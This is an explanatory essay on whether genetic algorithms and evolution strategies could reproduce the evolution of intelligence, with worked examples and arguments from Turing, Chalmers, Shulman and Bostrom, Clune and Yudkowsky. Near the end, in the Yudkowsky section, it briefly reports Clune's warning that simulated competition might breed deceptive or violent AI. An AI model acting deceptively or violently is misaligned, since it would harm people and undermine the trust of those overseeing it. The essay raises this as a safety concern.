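# Could genetic algorithms reproduce what natural selection produced?

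## How evolutionary algorithms work

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of how a brain works. An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that imitates selection by repeatedly varying a population of candidate solutions to a problem and keeping the better ones. It is an open question whether such a program could also produce general intelligence (the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of problem) and how much computation that would take.

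The idea attracts researchers because selection seems to need only random variation followed by the survival of the fitter variants. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, credited these rules in large part with the complexity of the living world, including human intelligence. Engineers who cannot explain intelligence might still be able to write down the rules that led to it.

### The conditions for selection

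The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions on which Darwin's argument rests: individuals in a population differ from one another, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in reproductive success. While all three hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

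The conditions don't require genes, cells or even life. Lewontin noted that inheritance could work through genes, other parts of the cell or culture, so long as parents and offspring correlate. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare molecules evolved. They mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with raw materials and an enzyme that copies it, and copying errors produced variants. The original RNA and one variant both doubled every minute, but in the presence of a substance that hinders copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the variant, which was resistant, took 2.0. At these slower rates, and with raw materials to spare, one variant molecule would leave about 40,000 times as many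 descendants in an hour as one original.

A string of symbols in computer memory can meet the conditions for natural selection. A program copies the string, changes a few symbols in the copy, and bases the number of further copies on a score. These conditions guarantee change but not complexity, let alone intelligence, and much of the disagreement about artificial evolution is about what else is needed.

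### The loop

Most evolutionary algorithms follow the same steps. In one of Mitchell's examples, a robot must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves.

The programmer begins with an encoding, a way of writing a candidate solution as data. Two bits are enough for one move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so 200 bits describe a route of 100 moves. There are 2^200 such strings, about 1.6 × 10^60, and no computer could try them all. The program therefore starts with a random sample, typically of 50 to 1,000 strings, nearly all of which encode useless routes.

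Next, a procedure called the fitness function gives each candidate a score. For the robot, this can be as simple as following the route and measuring how far from the exit the robot ends up, with a shorter distance meaning higher fitness.

The program then selects parents. Under fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's expected number of turns as a parent equals its fitness divided by the population's average fitness. Programmers often implement this as a roulette wheel that gives each candidate a slice proportional to its fitness and is spun once for each parent. In tournament selection, the program draws a few candidates at random, often just two, and the fittest becomes a parent. Adding 1,000 points to every candidate's score makes the slices of the roulette wheel almost equal, so selection nearly stops. The same change has no effect on tournament selection, which depends only on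 how the candidates rank. Both methods can choose candidates other than the best one, because copying only the best would soon fill the population with identical strings and leave nothing to recombine.

Crossover produces offspring from two parents by cutting both strings at the same random point and swapping the tails. Designers hope this will sometimes combine the good beginning of one route with the good ending of another. Programs usually apply crossover to a pair with a fixed probability, such as 0.7, and otherwise copy the parents unchanged. Mutation then flips each bit of each offspring with a small probability, such as one in a thousand.

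In the simplest version, the offspring replace the whole old population, and the program returns to the scoring step. Each pass through these steps is called a generation. Many programs also copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that it isn't lost by chance, which is called elitism.

The loop needs a stopping rule. Floreano and Mattiussi, in *Companion slides for the book Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, list three: stop when the program reaches the maximum fitness, when it finds a solution that is good enough, or when fitness has not improved for several generations. Mitchell says a run usually lasts 50 to 500 generations or more. Because chance plays a large part, two runs on the same problem can go quite differently, so researchers tend to report averages over many runs. Natural evolution has no stopping rule. Researchers call a process open-ended evolution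 if it keeps producing new and more complex forms without a fixed end point.

### One generation by hand

Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, works through a generation small enough to check on paper. There are four strings of eight bits, and the fitness of a string is the number of ones in it. Programmers know this exercise as OneMax; as the programming handbook *Clever Algorithms* points out, the score gives the number of correct bits and no hint of where they are. The population starts like this:

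| String | Fitness | Share of the wheel | Expected turns as parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | 2/12 | 0.67 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 6/12 | 2.00 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 1/12 | 0.33 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | 3/12 | 1.00 |

Total fitness is 12 and the average is 3. The program spins the wheel four times, and in Mitchell's example it lands on B and D for the first pair and on B and C for the second. A has a better score than C and misses out anyway. (In tournaments between two different strings, B would become a parent half the time, D a third of the time, A a sixth of the time and C never.)

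B and D cross over after the first bit. The first child gets B's first bit, a 1, and D's last seven bits, and the second child gets the remaining bits. B and C happen not to cross over, so their offspring are copies. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of the first child of B and D, and the first bit of the copy of B.

| Parents | After crossover | After mutation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 10110100 | 10110000 | 3 |
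| B and D | 01101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C | 11101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| B and C | 00100000 | 00100000 | 1 |

The total is now 14 and the average 3.5. The population as a whole has improved, even though the best string, with six ones, has disappeared.

Selection produced all the improvement in this example. The four chosen parents (B twice, C and D) have 16 ones between them, which raised the average from 3 to 4. Crossover moved ones between strings but left the total at 16. Both mutations turned a one into a zero, reducing the total to 14. The example exaggerates mutation. At a rate of one in a thousand per bit, one of the 32 bits would flip only about once in thirty generations.

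Mutation is needed, even though it looks purely harmful on these figures. The last bit is 0 in all four starting strings and all four offspring, so selection and crossover can't put a 1 there. Only mutation can, and with four strings it flips a given position about once in 250 generations. Crossover can bring scattered ones together. If the first two offspring in the second table crossed over after the fourth bit, one of their children would be 10111110, which has six ones again, including a 1 in the fourth position, where B had a 0.

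### Genotypes, phenotypes and landscapes

In OneMax the program scores the string itself. Usually the program varies an encoded description, called the genotype, and scores what it builds from that description, called the phenotype. The robot's genotype is 200 bits and its phenotype is a path across the floor. A living creature's genotype is its DNA and its phenotype is its body and behaviour, with a long process of growth in between. Artificial systems tend to skip the growth. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, regards this directness as the most striking difference between typical applications and nature. When the task is to find a short tour of several cities, for example, the genotype may simply be the list of cities in order.

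The route from genotype to phenotype matters because random changes act on the genotype, while selection acts on the phenotype. A random change may usually wreck the phenotype under one encoding but often produce a slightly different phenotype that still works under another. Evolvability is the ability of a genotype or an encoding to produce useful variation when changed at random.

A fitness landscape is a picture of all possible genotypes, with fitness as height and neighbours one variation apart. Evolution then looks like a population climbing uphill. Mitchell gives an example for a two-bit genotype, with heights of 0.7 for 00, 1.0 for 01, 0.1 for 10 and 0.0 for 11. Wherever a population starts, single-bit flips that raise fitness lead to 01.

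If the fitness of 10 is raised from 0.1 to 0.8, its two neighbours, 00 and 11, are both lower, so any single flip makes a string at 10 worse, although the best genotype is only two flips away. A point that is higher than all its neighbours but lower than the highest point overall is called a local optimum. The population can escape if both bits flip together, which happens about once in a million copies at a mutation rate of one in a thousand per bit. It may also escape through 00, whose fitness of 0.7 is close enough to 0.8 that roulette-wheel selection will often let it reproduce. If 00 had a fitness of zero, it would never be selected, and the population could not escape this way.

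How quickly evolution finds a solution depends heavily on the shape of the fitness landscape. OneMax is a smooth hill, on which every flip from 0 to 1 is a step up. If the fitness function instead gave one point to the string of all ones and zero to every other string, the landscape would be a plain with one spike, and evolution would do no better than guessing. Real problems fall between these extremes, and their position affects how search time grows with problem size.

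The picture is flawed for biology because an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it, as Mitchell notes, so the landscape shifts as the population moves. In Toffoli's example, a tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more sunlight and leaves more offspring, until the whole forest is taller and the same height no longer gives any advantage. A fixed fitness function leaves this effect out.

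### The families

The boundaries between types of evolutionary algorithm are loose. Mitchell reports that the field has no rigorous definition of "genetic algorithm" that everyone accepts, and Eiben and Smith treat the types as versions of one outline that differ in technical details. The types differ mainly in the kind of object that the program varies.

A genetic algorithm typically varies strings of symbols, as in the example above, by mutating and recombining them. An evolution strategy adds random amounts to vectors, which are lists of real numbers such as the dimensions of an aircraft wing. Evolutionary programming originally varied finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states and a table that gives, for each state and input, what to do and which state to enter next. The algorithm altered the table at random and used no crossover.

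Genetic programming evolves computer programs. The algorithm stores each program as a tree, because cutting the text of two programs at a random point and swapping the pieces would nearly always produce nonsense. In the tree for (x + 3) × y, the multiplication sign is at the top, with one branch for x + 3 and another for y. Crossover replaces a whole branch with a branch from another tree. If x × x replaces x + 3, the offspring is (x × x) × y, which a computer can still run.

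Neuroevolution is any evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units with an adjustable number, or weight, on each connection. Some versions vary only the weights, while others also vary the arrangement of connections or the rule by which the network learns. Either a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy can supply the variation, so a neuroevolution system may also belong to one of those families.

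### The evolution-strategy update and gradient descent

Evolution strategies can be reduced to a single line of arithmetic. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play video games and to control simulated robots with this update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

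Here θ (theta) is the current list of parameters, the numbers that the program can adjust; in a neural network they are the weights. The program makes N copies of θ and nudges each one in a random direction. The nudge for copy i is σ times ε_i, where ε_i (epsilon) is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero and σ (sigma) sets the overall size. The program then tests each copy and records its score, F_i, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls reward. Finally, it multiplies each random direction by its copy's score, adds up the results, and moves θ a short way in the direction of the sum, towards the nudges that scored well. The learning rate α (alpha) sets the length of this step.

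In a one-parameter example of the formula, θ starts at 2 and the score is −(θ − 5)², which is highest when θ is 5. With σ = 0.5 and two opposite nudges, ε = 1 and ε = −1, the copies are 2.5 and 1.5, and their scores are −6.25 and −12.25. The weighted sum is (−6.25 × 1) + (−12.25 × −1) = 6. Dividing by Nσ, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1, leaves 6. With α = 0.1, θ increases by 0.6 to 2.6, and its score improves from −9 to −5.76.

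Salimans and colleagues also tested nudges in opposite pairs to make the estimate less noisy. They replaced the raw scores with ranks so that one extremely good or bad copy could not skew the update to θ.

The population here is a cloud of variants around one parent. Each variant contributes to the next parent in proportion to its score, so no individual candidate survives in the ordinary sense. Suppose a game ends in either a win or a loss, so that the score is 1 or 0. A tiny change to one network will usually leave its score the same, and occasionally flip it. But the share of winning variants in the cloud changes gradually as the parent's parameters, θ, change, which gives the update a slope to follow. Salimans and colleagues describe the effect as a blurred version of the original objective.

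Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, calculates the slope of the error with respect to each parameter and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. In the one-parameter case, calculus gives the slope of −(θ − 5)² at θ = 2 as exactly 6, which matches what the evolution strategy found by trying two values. The advantage is large for a network with many weights, because one calculation covers them all, whereas random nudges may need more trials as the number of weights grows.

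Calculating the gradient, unlike selection, requires a chain of formulas leading from the parameters to the error. Part of that chain is missing when the score comes from a game, a physical robot or anything else whose inner workings the programmer cannot differentiate. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, has ways of estimating the missing part, but the estimates become poor when rewards are rare. *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution, gives the example of an employee who receives one disappointing bonus cheque at the end of the year and can hardly tell which of the year's actions caused it. The chapter argues that in such cases one may as well ignore the gradient and use a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy.

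### What the programmer decides

In one sense, evolutionary algorithms find solutions on their own. The robot's programmer does not have to know any route to the exit, because the search determines which strings to try, which pieces of them to keep and how to combine the pieces. As Toffoli points out, the code that selects and varies genotypes needs no information about what they mean, because the fitness function handles all of the interpretation. The same code can therefore evolve factory schedules or wing shapes.

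Before the first generation, the programmer still has to choose the encoding, the population size, the selection method, the operators that vary the candidates, the fitness function and, if the candidates act in a world, the world itself. Each choice limits what the search can find. Two hundred bits cannot describe a route of 101 moves, however long the program runs. If the programmer measures the robot's distance from the exit in a straight line, a robot stuck behind a wall right beside the exit will outscore one halfway along the correct path, and the whole population may then gather behind the wall.

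Toffoli argues that engineers tacitly put their own knowledge into the fitness function. Suppose someone wants to evolve a camera. If the fitness function rewards only a finished, working camera, selection cannot favour one design over another until the whole device appears by chance. For evolution to produce a camera in reasonable time, the function has to identify half-finished cameras and reward them in a sensible order. But anyone who can write such a function already knows a good deal about how to build a camera, which is the knowledge that using evolution was meant to make unnecessary.

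Toffoli says explicitly that this is an argument from principle, not an empirical assessment. He also accepts that a single component, such as a lens, can evolve quickly from a simple description of what it should do. The objection therefore applies most strongly to complicated designs with many interdependent parts, which is a problem for anyone hoping to evolve intelligence. Natural selection avoided this problem because, unlike an engineer who wants one particular result, it had no target. Toffoli observes that the process that produced the cheetah was not directed at making a fast animal. Any advantage would have done, and stealth or a different metabolism might have served as well.

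### Measuring the cost

Arguments about whether computers could repeat evolution's work are often about how much computation it would take. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that may have a fractional part. The rate of computation is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

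An evolutionary algorithm's total computation is roughly the number of candidates per generation, times the number of generations, times the FLOP needed to score one candidate. Flipping bits and swapping the tails of strings takes very little computation, so most of the total usually goes to scoring. How much scoring takes depends on what a candidate has to do before it can be scored.

A run with 1,000 candidates in each of 500 generations requires 500,000 tests. In this example, each candidate is a neural network that needs 10^12 FLOP for every second it is active, not counting the computation needed to simulate its surroundings. If one second is enough to judge a candidate, the run takes 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s finishes in a little over eight minutes. If judging a candidate takes a simulated year, because the algorithm is selecting for how well candidates learn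 from experience, the run takes about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the same machine needs about 500 years. A thousand such machines working in parallel would cut the time to six months, but the total computation would stay the same.

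## The argument that evolution can be repeated without understanding its products

A long evolutionary run makes sense only if there is reason to expect it to produce intelligence. The main reason people give is that natural selection has already done so once. This argument is nearly as old as the computer, and its supporters have drawn different conclusions from it.

### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, came to evolution while looking for a quicker way to program a machine than writing all the code by hand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need to store no more than about 10^9 binary digits to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they never had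 to throw anything away.

Turing suggested programming the mind of a child instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would keep the program short. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing pointed out that this resembles evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

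He expected the experimenter to be faster than nature. Survival is a slow way to measure which variant is better, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it faster. The experimenter also isn't limited to random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

An engineer can't trace a weakness to its cause in a machine that nobody understands, though. Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", especially late in its education. His experimenter seems to understand the child machine well enough to repair it, but to understand the educated machine hardly at all. An engineer who understands neither keeps only the advantage of judging machines faster than natural selection does.

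Turing also noticed that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted his machine to take instructions in a language as well. A basic evolutionary algorithm has no such channel. A tournament between two candidates provides one yes-or-no fact, however much the candidates did before they were scored.

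### Moravec and Hillis on doing without insight

The roboticist Hans Moravec was arguing from evolution by 1976, in a passage quoted in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012). Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Similarly, he thought, the existence of several intelligent animals should give engineers "great confidence" that they can produce intelligence.

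In a later essay on the website Edge, Moravec compared three routes to a machine with human-level intelligence. Engineers could work down from conscious reasoning or simulate nervous systems in detail, but as far as anyone knows, neither approach has ever produced a human-scale intelligence. The third route, gradual evolution, was "familiar ground". Moravec estimated that the mass of the largest nervous systems doubled about every 15 million years after the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms half a billion years ago. Some 33 doublings took it from half a microgram to about four kilograms. He reckoned that technology was growing more complex 10 million times as fast, doubling every eighteen months. He concluded that no great intellectual leaps should be necessary, because "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice".

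Moravec expected the market to do the selecting. Robots that sold well would have successors, just as our ancestors left descendants by surviving in their own time. This is a looser kind of evolution than a program that scores strings of bits, since human designers would produce each new model using whatever insight they had. Moravec also asked for "well-chosen selection criteria", which are harder to find than they may seem. A robot can sell well because it is cheap or charming rather than intelligent. Even nervous system mass, his own yardstick for animals, is a poor measure of intelligence, because elephants and whales have much heavier brains than people do.

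Danny Hillis, an inventor who pioneered parallel computers, was more willing to give up on understanding altogether. In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he noted that people had designed a recent go-playing program partly by hand, adjusting the number of layers and other settings and leaving the rest to learning. In humans, evolution made the equivalent adjustments. Hillis wanted to recreate that process inside the computer, and he accepted that "we could evolve an artificial intelligence without really quite understanding how it works". He had already evolved programs that sorted numbers more efficiently than any he could write. He could read every line of them but couldn't explain why they worked.

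Hillis suspected that such cases may have no explanation. Biologists have mapped every neuron of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only a few hundred, and still can't say how its nervous system works. He expected a complete map of the human brain to be no more enlightening. He argued that people understand things by turning them into stories of cause and effect, and that some things are too complicated for this. If he is right, engineers who wait until they understand intelligence may wait forever. But the worm is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a wiring map doesn't directly show how strongly each connection acts. The problem may be missing data rather than a limit on what people can understand.

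### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution did so, people can produce AI "before long", by which he means within centuries. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution needed no intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be much faster. He concludes that there will be AI unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

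Chalmers noted that a critic might resist the argument by holding that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, needed an enormous amount of luck, or had a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He responded by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises, so that a critic who believes in miracles or extraordinary luck has to deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way. The new wording does not answer the objection about complexity, because a history can be mechanical and still be too complex for engineers to reproduce.

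The argument also doesn't specify a method. Chalmers names artificial evolution as one possible route, alongside machine learning and brain emulation (simulating a brain neuron by neuron). He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms rather than building fast enough hardware, and he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half. He was cautious about artificial evolution because its pioneers, like those of other methods, had made optimistic predictions that failed.

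### Two arguments from the same fact

Shulman and Bostrom noticed that people use the fact of human evolution to support two different claims. The argument from problem difficulty says that since blind evolution found intelligence, the problem can't be too hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method or other. The argument from evolutionary algorithms says that engineers can get intelligence by running selection itself on fast enough computers. In slightly simplified wording, the premises are:

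| Premise | Problem difficulty | Evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution produced human intelligence. | needed | needed |
| If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | needed | needed |
| If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | needed | not needed |
| If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. | needed | not needed |
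| Before long, computers will be able to run genetic algorithms with as much total optimization power, on a human timescale, as natural selection used in our past. | not needed | needed |

Nobody in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence, but the claim that this was non-hard is much less secure. It means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human ones, so that most planets with life would evolve human-level intelligence. Earth's success is weak evidence for this, because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded. If the claim is false, both arguments are seriously weakened, and an engineer relying on selection might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success.

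The argument from problem difficulty then needs a premise linking evolution to engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this premise rests on optimism about human ingenuity, and that evidence for this optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Turing's remark about tracing weaknesses and Chalmers's about forethought are both attempts to supply that evidence. But someone with enough faith in engineers should expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, in which case it doesn't matter how intelligence evolved. The evolutionary evidence therefore makes a difference only to people with moderate confidence in engineers. Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the remaining premise, that engineers will probably get round to solving a problem that isn't extremely difficult.

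The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies less on ingenuity and more on computing power, which is also its weakness. Shulman and Bostrom judge that matching evolution by straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of steady growth in computing power, so the argument depends on how much computation a clever design could save, which they could not estimate. Failing that, they say, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty. But that argument could be sound even if genetic algorithms were useless, because engineers might succeed another way.

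The premise about computing power also specifies only how much optimization takes place, not what the optimization is for. In the exercise OneMax, the fitness of a string is its number of ones, so a genetic algorithm given all the computation that natural selection ever used would still produce a string of ones. The conclusion therefore follows only if the selection in the computer resembles the selection that led to intelligence in whatever respects mattered, and somebody has to know or guess what those respects were.

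### What the engineer has to understand

When people say evolution worked "without understanding", they could mean understanding of the selection loop, the evolved product, or the conditions under which selection produces intelligence.

The evolutionary loop is undisputed. Selection happens wherever Lewontin's three conditions hold, whether or not anyone understands it. A programmer has to understand the loop to write it, but it is short enough to fit on a page.

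The argument is right that the engineer does not have to understand the product. Selection responds to what a phenotype does, so the mechanism inside can be tangled, as it was in Hillis's sorting programs. But the engineer must still be able to tell a better candidate from a worse one. An engineer can see that a mind has solved a puzzle without knowing how the mind works, but the puzzle has to suit the candidates' abilities. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) repeats an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagined breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. As with Toffoli's camera, the test would give no guidance until most of the work was over, in this case until something roughly as intelligent as a child had evolved.

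The engineer may still need to understand the conditions, which include the encoding, the fitness function and the world in which candidates live. No one had to understand them for evolution to work, because Earth's conditions already existed, whereas an engineer has to create a world in the computer. Copying everything would require no knowledge of which features mattered, but Shulman and Bostrom call the computing requirements of the extreme case, a simulation accurate down to the microphysics, "utterly infeasible". An engineer who leaves most of nature out risks omitting something that intelligence depended on.

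An engineer trying to evolve intelligence could easily choose the wrong conditions without noticing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence has disadvantages, including higher energy use and slower growth to maturity, and that an animal likely to die young has little time to benefit from learning. A simulated world that was slightly too deadly might therefore select against learning for a million generations, and the engineer would see only that nothing interesting was happening. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* examines the claim that evolutionary algorithms and their environments must be "carefully chosen and delicately balanced" to give good results in a feasible time. If that is true of intelligence, choosing the conditions could be most of the problem.

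Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful. They think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that most resembles nature, and they suggest building one that rewards abstract reasoning over fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They may well be right, and this could save a great deal of computation. But designing such an environment relies on knowledge about what makes intelligence evolve. An engineer without that knowledge would need more computation, and the argument from evolution doesn't show that an engineer could do without both.

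### AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune has built a research programme on the idea that a simple process can produce intelligence. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and hope that somebody will eventually combine them. He lists more than fifty candidate components, including kinds of memory and methods of exploration, and expects combining them to be very hard because a component that works well with some may fail with others. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as many of the components as possible automatically.

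Clune gives two reasons for expecting this to work. The first is that machine learning has repeatedly replaced hand-made parts with learned ones. In computer vision, researchers spent years specifying the edges and textures a program should look for, until networks that learned their own features began to do better around 2012. The second is that an algorithm of this kind has succeeded before. He calls it "the only approach that we are certain can work", although he adds that evolution on Earth had the right conditions.

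The programme has three parts, which Clune calls pillars. One is to search automatically for a network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections. Animal brains consist of many different modules wired together in a particular way, and he finds it daunting to design anything like that by hand.

Another pillar is to search for the learning algorithm. An outer loop tests learners on many tasks and improves them, while in an inner loop each learner works on its current task. Evolution was an enormously wasteful outer loop, and it produced animal brains whose inner loop can learn something new from a few examples. In one version of the method, the outer loop looks for starting weights from which gradient descent can learn a new task in very few steps. In another, the weights stay fixed while the network works on a task, and the network stores what it learns in its changing activity.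 Neural networks usually overwrite old skills when they learn new ones, and Clune and colleagues used an outer loop to find a remedy, which they tested on 600 tasks in sequence.

The third pillar is generating the learning environments and presenting them in an order that suits the learner. Clune considers this the hardest and least understood part of the programme.

Clune expects the result to be a complex machine whose inner workings people don't understand, and he doesn't think anyone needs to define general intelligence in advance because "we will know it when we see it". He also says that nobody knows all the ingredients that made natural evolution so effective. He proposes automating the search for those conditions too, which requires a way to score environments. Clune says he has ideas about how to do this but no answer. He thinks the most promising idea is to reward environments that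 are neither too easy nor too hard, and in which skills from earlier environments help. If this rule were enough, the engineer would have to understand only one principle instead of a whole curriculum. That is much less to understand, but it is still knowledge of the conditions, which nobody had in 2019.

Clune also insists that his programme is not an "evolutionary approach", because gradient-based methods could run the outer loop just as well. On this view, the history of life shows that some simple outer loop can produce intelligence, but leaves open whether to use a genetic algorithm. He thought AI-generating algorithms would probably beat the manual approach to general AI, but he was highly uncertain and said he would be much more confident if vastly more computation were available.

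He has continued the programme. In April 2026 he gave a talk entitled *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models* (foundation models are large networks trained on very broad data). He also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company worth more than US$4 billion according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will be AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". These sums reflect investors' hopes and are not evidence that anyone has found the missing principle for generating environments.

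### Building what nobody understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objected to this way of thinking. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), he argued that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, not about the thing they are ignorant of. Not knowing how a neural network solves a problem therefore can't be what makes the network good at solving it. He listed five popular schemes for building AI, one of which was to evolve it using a huge amount of computing power. He thought all five appealed to people because they made it possible to believe in success without knowing how intelligence works.

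Yudkowsky also used birds, but to make nearly the opposite point from Moravec's. He argued that someone who knows only that birds somehow fly will find it hard to build a flying machine. They need the concept of lift, which explains how something quite unlike a bird could fly. Both men can be right, because birds proved that flight was possible but gave very little help with designing a wing.

Moravec and Hillis claimed only that ignorance needn't prevent evolution from working, not that it makes evolution work, so Yudkowsky's point about ignorance doesn't refute them. He agrees with their claim, writing that evolving AI "will eventually work" given enough resources, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon and a simulation of a quintillion planets.

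He is more convincing when he compares such researchers to alchemists, who could not say why any of their recipes should yield gold and so had no reason to expect it. Suppose a team runs an evolutionary algorithm for a year and gets nothing resembling intelligence. They may need ten times as much computation or a different simulated world, and they can't tell which from the fact that evolution once succeeded. One commenter on the essay replied that some systems may just be a mass of details, with no powerful insight to find. Hillis would agree that a mind could be like this, but the conditions that produce minds could still be simple enough to write down, and Clune's programme depends on their being so.

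Yudkowsky also objected that even if people could build an AI they didn't understand, they would have no grounds for predicting that it would do anything good. Clune concedes much of this. He thinks an AI-generating algorithm is less likely than the manual approach to produce an AI that shares human values, and warns that simulating nature's competition might breed violence and deception because those traits help competitors win. These safety concerns are reasons to avoid the method or use it very carefully, but they don't affect whether it would produce intelligence.

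*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI* looks at first like a change of mind. It is a later page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. It rejects the idea that people must understand intelligence to produce it, because natural selection produced it without any understanding and gradient descent, the source of the field's recent successes, doesn't require people to understand it either. According to the page, understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice".

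The 2008 essay already conceded that evolution would work in the end, so the two texts don't conflict about what is possible. They differ over how much understanding helps. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that once scientists achieve insight things get "much easier to do", that working without it is difficult and tedious, and that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks himself. Networks trained by gradient descent have since got a long way without that insight, so the later page leaves open whether insight helps at all.

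Gradient descent only partly supports the argument from evolution. The engineers who use it don't understand the finished network, but they choose the training data and the measure of error, and they learn from experience which choices work. Their success is good evidence that people can build something whose inner workings they can't explain. It doesn't show that they could have done so without a suitable training task, and nobody yet knows what task would be suitable for evolving intelligence from scratch.

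## The argument that evolution's resources cannot be matched

Even an engineer who found a suitable task might not have enough computing power for the run. Natural selection acted across a whole planet for more than three billion years, and nobody had to simulate the physical world in which it happened. A programmer who wants a simulated animal to swim must also compute how the water moves. On this view, artificial selection will run out of computing power long before it produces intelligence.

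In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014), the roboticist Winfield argued that evolution's resources cannot be matched. He was partly answering Chalmers and others who expected artificial evolution to lead to AI beyond the human level, and he thought the energy cost would be colossal. Shulman and Bostrom also thought a straightforward simulation of evolution was out of reach. The argument rests on a few very large numbers, and several of them contain errors, so the arithmetic is worth redoing.

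### Counting organisms and neurons

According to figures that Shulman and Bostrom collected, about 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other single cells without a nucleus), 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people are alive today. They also cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. The bottom of that range must be too low if it includes prokaryotes, because more than 10^30 are alive now.

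But counting every organism overstates the work required. Computers run on electricity, so an engineer does not need to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, and inventing those may have taken a large part of evolution's effort. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider counting only organisms with nervous systems, which first appeared less than a billion years ago. This excludes all prokaryotes.

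An engineer who starts from neurons could leave out the way genomes are organised, which Baum argued is a valuable representation for evolutionary search. Genomes are much older than neurons. If Baum is right, billions of years of microbial evolution produced an encoding with good evolvability, and the engineer has to find one somewhere else.

The number of animals is also a poor guide to how much computation is needed, because most of the computation goes into scoring them. To score an animal for intelligence, a program probably has to simulate its brain developing, learning and thinking, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. A honeybee has just under a million, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately err on the high side by giving all 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total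 of 10^19 × 10^5 = 10^24. Multiplying by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals brings the total to 10^25 neurons alive at any one time.

Human brains hardly affect this figure. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each. That is under 10^18 neurons altogether, or less than one ten-millionth of the total.

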